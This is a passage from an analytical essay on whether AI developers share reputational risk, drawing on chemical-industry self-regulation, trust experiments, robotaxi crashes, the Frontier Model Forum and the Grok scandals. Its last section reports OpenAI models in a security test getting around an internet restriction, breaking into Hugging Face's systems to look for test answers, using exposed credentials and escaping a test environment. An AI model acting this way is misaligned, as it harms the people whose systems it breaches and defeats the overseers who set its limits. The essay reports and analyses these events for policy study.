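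The two findings do not directly contradict each other, since one concerns reactions to accidents and the other pollution. If the programme made accidents rarer, investors may have been right to worry less. But if investors had thought members' plants were safer, members' shares should have held up better than non-members' after an accident at another company, and Barnett and King found no such difference. Investors seem to have been reassured by how members dealt with the public, not by a belief that members were more careful.

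This need not have involved deception. Fear of chemical plants may have been exaggerated after Bhopal, in which case honest information would have reduced it. But a programme can reassure people whether or not their fear is justified. King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with fishermen, who lose income if they overfish, whatever anyone thinks of them. Pollution hurt the chemical companies mainly by damaging their reputation, so their association could protect them by changing what people believed.

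The five AI developers would face the same temptation. When all five are careless, each loses an average of 150 a year to scandals, and buying the precaution together would leave each only 20 better off. A joint publicity campaign that halved the damage from every scandal would save each firm 75, so they would prefer it even if it cost them 50 each. After that, buying the precaution together would leave each firm only 5 better off. If the campaign cut the damage from 600 to less than 200, the precaution would not be worth buying even if all five paid, although a scandal would do as much harm to the public as before.

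## Do people blame all AI for one system's failure? Experiments and robotaxi crashes

After Bhopal, most Americans judged chemical companies as a single industry. Psychologists have tested whether people treat AI systems the same way by describing one system's failure and then asking about others. They usually find that distrust spreads to the other systems. But robotaxi companies, whose AI failures are unusually well documented, have mostly succeeded or failed because of their own records.

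### One bad assistant

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, with a deadline to meet. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malware to have an excuse for falling behind. The malware disrupted its coworkers' jobs and got many of them into trouble. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

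Participants then rated the assistant and either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, they judged how likely each was to behave badly, for example by doing something illegal. Other scales covered good behaviour and whether the assistant deserved moral concern.

The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal, a name that pilot participants had found neither strongly human nor strongly machine-like. This time participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows how much higher the ratings for bad behaviour were among people who had read about the sabotage. The last column divides the increase in the group's rating by the increase in the culprit's.

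| Culprit | Group | Increase for culprit | Increase for group | Group relative to culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human assistant | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | Humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

In the first experiment, the sabotage accounted for about 13% of the variation in how participants rated the group's tendency to behave badly. Spillover was somewhat larger for chatbots than for human assistants, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). In the second experiment, the sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general but not of humans in general, and this difference was significant. The effects on the other two scales were mostly smaller.

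Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another, as they often see members of groups they don't belong to. But participants who had just read about the AI saboteur still rated AIs in general at 3.61 for bad behaviour, lower than the roughly 4.1 that humans in general scored whether or not Ezal had misbehaved. People already know that some humans sabotage their employers, so they learn little from one more case. They have met far fewer AIs, so it may be reasonable for them to learn more from each one.

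The second experiment also can't show why human spillover disappeared, because Manoli and colleagues changed several things at once and did not test the explanations separately. They named the assistant, widened the group from assistants to all humans, and asked everyone about both humans and AIs. They also excluded 182 of the 866 people recruited for this experiment, mostly for incomplete answers or failed attention and comprehension checks, so the results describe unusually attentive readers.

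### Mistakes by government algorithms

Most AI failures that people hear about are errors, not sabotage. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies of such errors, with 3,724 participants. In one, people read an article based on a case in Arkansas, where the state had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate.

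The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. They use the term "algorithmic transference" for this tendency to generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's.

Participants' belief that algorithms resemble one another seems to explain much of the gap. In a study, 502 people rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people doing the same work are, and this accounted statistically for about 70% of the gap. Knowing more about AI made no difference. In another experiment, some participants were told that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. They rated the second algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those not told this, and their rating no longer differed significantly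 from the rating given to a second person. The gap also disappeared when a human made the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

These studies had no comparison group that hadn't heard of a failure, so they can't show how much the news changed people's opinions. Some participants may have already expected more mistakes from algorithms. The contractor experiment makes it less likely that this fully explains the results. But it directly told participants that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which was the belief being tested. A company that only says it is different from its rivals might be much less persuasive.

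Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later ran four experiments for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* and again found that people generalized more from AI errors than from comparable human ones. They offer a different explanation, which is that participants seemed to think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If so, a developer might limit the damage by showing that it has fixed the fault, even if people still think all AI systems are alike.

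*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people avoid unrelated ones. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that it made people less willing to use them. In the later paper's own experiment, 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. When people rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks had little in common. They also revised their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Good experiences can therefore carry over as well as bad ones, but a developer may need a long run of them to change a settled opinion.

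### The company or the technology

None of these experiments measured how one AI company's failure affects its competitors. Their questions were about AIs in general, or about an algorithm doing the same job for another government agency. Someone who trusts AI less after reading about a failure could still trust one developer much more than another. To test spillover between companies, researchers would have to describe a failure at one named developer, ask about its competitors, and compare the answers with those of people who hadn't read about a failure.

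One system's failure would probably do more harm to other companies that sell AI if people blamed the technology rather than the company responsible. Research conflicts on which they blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier work in which people thought worse of the AI after a moral violation, but not of the organisation or programmers behind it. Manoli and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them.

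One of Longoni and colleagues' smaller studies comes closest to a test with brands. The researchers told 299 people about a scandal over wrongly calculated benefits and attributed it to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Participants thought that people, not algorithms, had made most of the decisions behind the brand's scandal. So a failure may hurt rivals less if the public sees it as one company's bad management. The developer responsible would therefore prefer to call it a problem with AI, while its rivals would prefer to blame its managers. Union Carbide's chairman similarly called Bhopal an industry issue.

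Other research on named brands provides little evidence about spillover. An article in The Conversation reports that Tesla's name reduced the perceived risk of a self-driving car four times as much as Ford's did, but the researchers were not comparing reactions to a failure. In April 2021, after a fatal Tesla crash that early reports linked to the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system, YouGov measured a 12.4-point fall in Tesla's "Buzz" score, which tracks whether people have heard good or bad things about a brand. Detecting spillover would require checking whether other carmakers' scores fell too.

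### Uber's fatal crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, who should have intervened, had been looking at her phone.

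Uber stopped its tests everywhere, and a few other companies stopped theirs too. Toyota paused because it thought the crash might have upset its test drivers, the start-up nuTonomy paused in Boston at the city's request, and the chipmaker Nvidia, an Uber supplier, suspended its tests on public roads. Waymo, Google's sister company, continued, and its chief executive said he was confident that its cars could have handled such a situation. Statements like this encourage outsiders to blame only the company responsible.

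Regulators also distinguished between companies. Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing but let its competitors continue. California's first rules for testing cars without a driver took effect two weeks after the crash, as planned, and Waymo received the first permit that October. A bill in Congress that would have allowed many more self-driving cars on the roads failed that year, but some senators had been holding it up before the crash, so it is unclear how much Herzberg's death affected the outcome.

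Public trust in self-driving cars in general fell. Hawkins reports in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that 73% of Americans told the motoring organisation AAA they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The figure had been 63% in late 2017 but 78% at the start of that year, so the crashes may have undone a recent improvement rather than created a new fear. Uber's crash may also not have been the only cause, because five days after Herzberg's death a Tesla running on Autopilot crashed in California and killed its driver. Many people may not have distinguished Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, from a car meant to drive itself.

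A survey that named companies had different results. In March and April 2018, after both crashes, the car-shopping site Autolist asked 1,326 consumers which company they trusted most to bring a self-driving car to market. CleanTechnica's *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech* (2018) reports that 32% chose Tesla, 15% Toyota, 6% Uber and less than 1% Waymo. InsideEVs' *Tesla Ranks Tops In Autonomous Driving Survey* reports that Tesla still came first a year later, with 24%.

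People were willing to rank the companies, but their ranking didn't follow the companies' safety records. Tesla came first just after a fatal crash, while few respondents chose Waymo, which had avoided one. The survey asked only for a favourite, so Waymo's low share doesn't mean people distrusted it, and many may not have heard of it. But a company gains little from a good safety record if the public doesn't know the company exists.

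### Cruise's crash and what it left out

By August 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo both had permission to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, notes that an independent engineering consultant thought no prudent human driver could have avoided hitting her. The car then dragged her 20 feet, which Cruise left out of its initial report to regulators. She survived with severe injuries.

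On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise soon halted its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in penalties to state and federal authorities, including $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. That was small next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Losing its permits and officials' confidence evidently hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did.

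The accident could have hurt other operators. In November 2023, Waters warned in *Cruise's driverless car accident underlines the risks of AI* that it might weaken trust in the technology and provoke tough regulation. He thought the industry could avoid a years-long setback if Cruise and its rivals acted quickly and showed they had learned from the accident.

Waymo kept its permits. In February 2024 state officials suspended its application to expand into Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco while they reviewed it. The suspension could have lasted up to 120 days, but they approved the application on 1 March over objections from local governments. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week in 2023 to 200,000 in February 2025 and, a year later, to more than 400,000. Much of this growth came from new cities and more cars, so it doesn't measure what Waymo gained from Cruise's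 collapse. But any harm from Cruise's scandal was too small or brief to stop Waymo from growing.

Cruise lost its whole business, while Waymo suffered at most a short delay. Cruise therefore almost certainly bore much more than one-third of the loss, the share at which precaution becomes worthwhile for the five developers. An operator that learned from this case would have good reason to be careful and to be honest with regulators, even without an industry body to enforce such conduct.

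### What the public thinks of robotaxis

Losing trust in other AI systems is one typical reaction to an AI failure, according to the abstract of De Freitas's article in Harvard Business Review (2025). National polls show little sign of this after the Cruise crash. In AAA's surveys, 9% of drivers trusted self-driving cars in both early 2023 and early 2024. The share who were afraid of them rose more sharply, from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, but that was before the crash. J.D. Power's confidence index was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in 2024, and it was still 39 in 2026, according to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026).

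Yearly polls can miss a fall in trust that lasts a few months. Trust was also already so low that a crash could not lower it much further. Still, the polls make it hard to argue that Cruise caused a lasting loss of confidence in robotaxis.

Some later rules apply to every operator. Starting in July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also requires companies to move their cars out of an area when told to, and to give emergency services a way to contact them. But San Francisco's fire department had complained about both Cruise and Waymo cars getting in its way before the October crash, so the law can't be attributed to Cruise alone. Federal regulators loosened some crash-reporting requirements in 2025.

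More than nine in ten Americans had never ridden in a driverless car as of February 2026, according to a survey in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). In March, 53% of 2,081 respondents were unwilling to use a robotaxi, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. National polls about robotaxis therefore mostly measure the attitudes of people who know the technology only from the news.

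Opinion of robotaxis is more favourable where they operate. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Familiarity with the cars may have reassured people, much as plant tours seem to have reassured the neighbours of chemical companies. But Waymo chose where to launch, and people in places such as San Francisco may have been keener on the technology from the start. A survey of the same cities before and after Waymo arrived would be better evidence.

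People can also think poorly of a particular company's technology. Molla (2025) reports in *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* that about half of Americans thought Tesla's "full self-driving" feature should be illegal, and about a third said it made them less likely to buy a Tesla.

### When a good record helps

In December 2023, two months after the Cruise crash, Waymo published an analysis of 7.1 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. Its cars had three crashes that caused an injury, compared with about 20 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has since extended these comparisons to many more miles and still reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

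These figures come from Waymo's own researchers, and they depend on how closely the roads and conditions of the human drivers used for comparison match Waymo's. But companies must also report crashes to the authorities, so outsiders can check some of the numbers. A company that hid crashes would risk losing its permits, as happened to Cruise.

Cruise had also published favourable figures, saying earlier in 2023 that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. The figures did not protect it once officials stopped believing what it told them. The two companies probably fared differently because of Waymo's record and a licensing system that allowed officials to punish one company at a time. Consumers had less influence, since most of them had no experience of either company.

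Even a large robotaxi fleet takes a long time to show that its death rate is lower than average. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to establish this with 95% confidence. Injuries are much more common, which is why 7.1 million miles were enough to show a difference in injury rates.

Frontier AI developers could publish similar records of everyday failures, such as false statements or lost data, if they agreed on how to count them. A record free of catastrophes would be harder to interpret. If a model has never helped anyone make a biological weapon, that may be because its safeguards work or because nobody capable has tried. Outsiders would have to judge this danger from inspections and tests.

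Waymo's success also makes its reputation more important to other robotaxi operators. Longoni and colleagues cite research suggesting that a scandal spreads further when the company involved is typical of its category, as when trouble over Burger King's meat lowered people's opinion of Wendy's. Cruise was one of two prominent operators in 2023, but many Americans now see Waymo as the typical robotaxi company. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some had illegally passed stopped school buses. If one of those cars had killed a child, smaller operators could have found it much harder to distance themselves from Waymo than Waymo did from Cruise.

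## The Frontier Model Forum: what the developers' first joint body does

State officials, not rival robotaxi companies, punished Cruise for hiding part of what its car had done. Frontier AI developers have had a body through which they could police one another since July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the membership was unchanged in June 2026. Members share research and warn one another of threats, but the Forum does not inspect, grade or punish them.

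### Why the founders started it

*Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, the founders' joint announcement of 26 July 2023, lists four aims for the Forum: to advance safety research, identify good practice for releasing models, work with policymakers and others, and support uses of AI that benefit society. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, a page from the same period, adds that governments and industry agreed on the need for "appropriate guardrails". Neither a shared reputation nor the threat of regulation appears among these reasons.

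The timing suggests that government pressure mattered anyway. Days earlier, President Biden had met seven AI companies, including all four founders, to seek voluntary safeguards and discuss future regulation. AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023) linked the Forum to growing scrutiny from government and the public. The companies' commitments to the White House included setting up or joining a forum for sharing information about risks, so the founders were partly keeping a promise. They had also agreed to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect, so they knew that binding rules might follow. The pressure was still milder than what nuclear operators faced, because the White House had no licences to revoke.

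### Members, money and board

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. According to the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to society, publish guidelines for measuring and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders, and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years. The published terms don't provide for later checks that a member still meets them.

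The Forum is small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The money comes from members' fees, which averaged about $500,000 per company in 2025, compared with about $3.8 million per utility in INPO's 2010 budget. The annual report gives no number of employees, but if each specialist cost $250,000 a year, the Forum's 2025 revenue would pay for only 12.

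The executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board with one representative from each member. Four of the six representatives work in policy or global affairs, and none is a chief executive. By contrast, INPO dealt directly with chief executives, who could order changes. The founders planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance doesn't mention one.

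### What it has produced

The Forum's research grants and published methods mainly reduce risks to the public. Its work to prevent others from copying members' models protects the members' business at least as much as it protects the public, and its other work does some of both.

The grants come from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund that the four founders and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. The Forum took over the fund's management after its previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. One recipient, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academics can use the test too, so it gives the fund's backers little advantage over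 competitors.

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. The technical reports cover safety frameworks, including how to test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and use outside assessors. A brief from May 2025 describes emerging agreement on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Members do not have to follow the advice in these publications, which companies outside the Forum can also read for free.

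In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and dangerous capabilities such as skill at making biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The weaknesses include jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a warning can help a developer protect its own model before anyone attacks it. The agreement suggests that members expect a rival's failure to hurt them, or at least that they expect warnings in return, because otherwise they would have no reason to warn one another.

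The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. It includes no figures and no example of an attack that a warning prevented. The agreement's full text isn't public either, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share. Developers outside the Forum don't receive the warnings, so their models may keep a weakness that all six members have fixed. The Forum plans to try sharing with some of these developers.

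The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) covers what companies should tell the government. The Forum distinguishes continuous, voluntary sharing from incident reports, which a company sends to an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. It wants narrow definitions of the incidents that companies must report, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. It thinks that companies should generally share near misses through voluntary channels, and that using those channels should not create a duty to report.

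The Forum is right that companies that fear penalties will share less. But its approach would leave regulators dependent on companies to volunteer early warnings. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a near miss that Three Mile Island's operators badly needed to hear about. In American aviation, pilots report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar compromise for AI could keep the government informed without discouraging candor.

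The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that he would not advocate specific measures. But in his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. He also called for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share. This may be good advice, but it would also suit the Forum's members.

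The members' commercial interests are clearest in their work on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs to acquire its abilities cheaply. The Forum uses the term "adversarial distillation" for malicious copying, which often breaks the original developer's terms of use. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to help detect such copying by Chinese competitors.

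The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* presents copying as a safety problem, because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole adds that if the copier releases its model openly, criminals can use it without worrying that safeguards will stop them. That risk is real, but members would want to stop copying even if every copy were safe, because it lets a competitor sell similar abilities without paying for the research behind them. The Forum's list of targeted abilities includes mathematics and general reasoning, which any competitor would want. Treating copying as a security threat presumably also lets members discuss it under an agreement that covers only safety and security.

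### What INPO could do that the Forum can't

The table compares the Forum's published arrangements with INPO's in about 2010.

| Feature | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | About 20 people inspected each site every two years | Applicants supply evidence of their safety processes |
| Ratings | Grades from 1 to 5, which the chief executives heard together | None |
| Penalties | Embarrassment in front of peers and higher insurance premiums | None |
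| Expulsion | A utility outside INPO risked losing its insurance | No published procedure |
| Recourse to a regulator | INPO told the NRC about serious problems | No published duty to report a member |

The Forum could withhold its warnings from a member that behaved badly, but that would be a much weaker threat than the loss of insurance or a licence. It could also backfire, because that member's models would become less secure and a resulting scandal could hurt everyone.

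The Forum has made some progress on trade secrets and antitrust law, two obstacles that the National Commission expected an INPO for oil companies to face. Its members have worked out legal and technical arrangements for exchanging sensitive information in confidence. But inspecting a rival's unreleased model would expose far more than sharing a list of jailbreaks would, and Meserole's request for clearer guidance implies that companies are still unsure what antitrust law allows.

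### Do members behave better than non-members?

Forum members scored better than other companies on the voluntary commitments that AI developers made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company had outsiders search its models for faults. The scores were based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six Forum members took the top six places with at least 60% each, so the other ten companies must have averaged less than 48%. Only five companies, all members, scored above zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

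Some of this gap comes from how the study measured compliance. Three of the 30 criteria concern sharing information with other companies or having a forum for doing so, so joining the Forum could itself have added up to ten percentage points to a company's score. The Forum also requires members to publish safety guidelines, and Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had published. Some of the other signatories mostly don't develop models, so commitments such as protecting model weights were a poor fit for them.

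Membership is also hard to separate from early enthusiasm for the commitments, because the Forum's six current members were all among the first seven companies to sign. The other early signer, Inflection, scored lower than all of them, but most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows a similar gap. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The maximum score was 4.3. Among the Forum's members, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, an average of 2.07. The five non-members averaged 0.64, and the best of them, the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.88. The Index did not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

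The members' scores also differ widely. Anthropic's score was twice Meta's, and Meta's was closer to Z.ai's than to Google DeepMind's. xAI is the only American non-member, and the others are Chinese or French and operate under different laws. The institute also gives credit for engaging with its questionnaire, and Z.ai was the only non-member to return it, while all four members did.

Neither comparison shows that the Forum made its members more careful, because it admits only companies that can show a record of work on safety. A company with a safety team and a published framework would probably score well whether it joined or not. King and Lenox found the opposite pattern in Responsible Care, whose members polluted more than similar companies. The Forum doesn't seem to have become a refuge for the worst performers, but that may only be because its entry conditions keep them out.

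To estimate the Forum's effect, researchers would need a comparison over time, like those made for Responsible Care. Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months after the founders, would be the obvious cases, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, and the first edition of the Index came out in December 2024, after both had joined. A new White House accord may give researchers another chance. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that xAI and Nvidia, which weren't Forum members, signed it in September alongside four companies that were. If either later joins the Forum, researchers could score it before and after.

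Recent changes among the members don't suggest that the Forum has much influence over them. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Index, Meta's grade rose from D to D+ while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C. The Forum published reports on thresholds in June 2025 and third-party assessments that August. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that developers' safety frameworks, including those of four members, sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. All four had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

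### Sharing knowledge or looking responsible

A defender of the Forum can answer that it never promised to punish anyone. Its mandates are to identify good practice, advance research and help companies and governments share information, and members could be less open if they feared penalties. INPO showed that candour and penalties can coexist, but the risk is a reason for a young body to begin with sharing information.

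Sharing research can even end free riding if it makes a precaution cheap enough. In the five-developer example, the precaution costs a firm 10 and saves it only 6 when outsiders blame all five equally. If joint research cut the cost to 5, every firm would buy the precaution without inspections or fines. If the cost fell only to 7, none would, although each purchase would still save the industry 30. The Forum is therefore most useful for precautions that are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, such as a new safety test or a fix for a jailbreak. Shared research does little to reduce what a developer loses by delaying a profitable model.

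A critic can point out that membership is an easy way to look responsible. The fees are trivial for these companies, since Google's parent company made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. A company that already qualifies can join without changing how it builds or releases models. If lawmakers treat membership as proof of care, the Forum could weaken the case for regulation without making any model safer, much as a publicity campaign would protect the five developers. No study has measured whether lawmakers treat it this way.

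The Forum's record fits the defender's description better, because it has paid for useful tests and set up a working channel between competitors. But it has been slow to include governments, which was part of its founding purpose. In May 2026, almost three years after its launch, it was still exploring how to share information with them. A month later, Meserole told Congress that the latest models' hacking abilities followed a trend visible for years, but that policymakers had been relatively unaware of it.

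Three of the Forum's four founders are reportedly planning a separate body for standards, so they seem to agree that the Forum isn't the place to set and enforce rules. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they modelled the new body on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but had not specified its enforcement powers.

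## Grok and the 2026 agent intrusion: who was blamed

The Frontier Model Forum has no procedure for punishing a developer whose model causes harm, so customers, officials and rival companies decide whom to blame. They mostly blamed Elon Musk's company xAI when its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and later produced sexualised images of real people. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, suspicion spread beyond OpenAI, partly because other developers found that their own models had done similar things.

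### Grok's posts and images

In July 2025 Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers users publicly on Elon Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the bot, not the underlying language model. Anyone who accepted that explanation had little reason to suspect other companies' chatbots. But xAI's rivals didn't obviously benefit from the incident. Within a week the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it set for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

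The second scandal was more serious. According to CNN (2026), Grok could generate pornographic images of women and children without their consent for weeks before xAI stopped it. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. British and European regulators opened investigations into X. All of these measures targeted only Musk's companies.

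Some new rules applied regardless of which company's model was used. In February Britain brought into force a law against creating intimate images of people without their consent. The US Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue. Parliament had approved the British law in 2025, before the scandal, so Grok probably affected its timing more than its content.

News coverage could still have hurt other developers. A CNN article about staff leaving several AI companies described the backlash and also covered a dispute at OpenAI over a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The two matters were quite different, but a casual reader might have concluded that the whole industry was careless about pornography.

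### What rivals' staff said about xAI

xAI released its Grok 4 model the day after the antisemitic posts, without publishing a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a departure from the practice of other major developers, as Fortune (2025) reported. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but insisted that "it's not about competition", according to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible”*.

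Both men posted on social media as individuals. The Frontier Model Forum had no authority over xAI, which wasn't a member. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it had not released the results.

The critics' own employers had imperfect records. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model, and Google didn't publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro until weeks after releasing the model. Marks acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with their release practices. The Future of Life Institute's index that summer found that none of the major developers was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced models. Marks and Barak were therefore asking xAI to meet a low standard, which was to test its models before release and publish the results.

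xAI published a safety report for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after the release. The criticism may have helped, but xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gave it another reason to document its tests. Nor did the report prevent the image scandal a few months later. By July 2026 xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh in the institute's ranking, as Axios reported, and it was the only American company with a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

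### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had meant to keep them off the internet, and no human had told them to attack anyone, but the models got around the internet restriction and broke into part of OpenAI's research network. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test, and obtained some private data.

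Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For five days, outsiders knew that an AI agent had broken into a company but not which developer was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The day before that announcement, it had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

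OpenAI (2026) called the break-in unprecedented but said it expected such incidents to become more common as models with similar skills spread. It invited security teams to apply for access to its models, so it was advertising the models' abilities while admitting what they had done. A week later it disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

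OpenAI accepted more of the blame in its longer account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams had noticed models reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI also had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A more careful developer might have avoided both failures.

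But OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and said that it pointed to risks that "extend beyond OpenAI". This resembles the Union Carbide chairman's claim that Bhopal was an issue for the whole chemical industry. OpenAI had better grounds than he did, because by then other developers had found intrusions of their own. OpenAI had also delayed its own work. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

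### How other companies reacted

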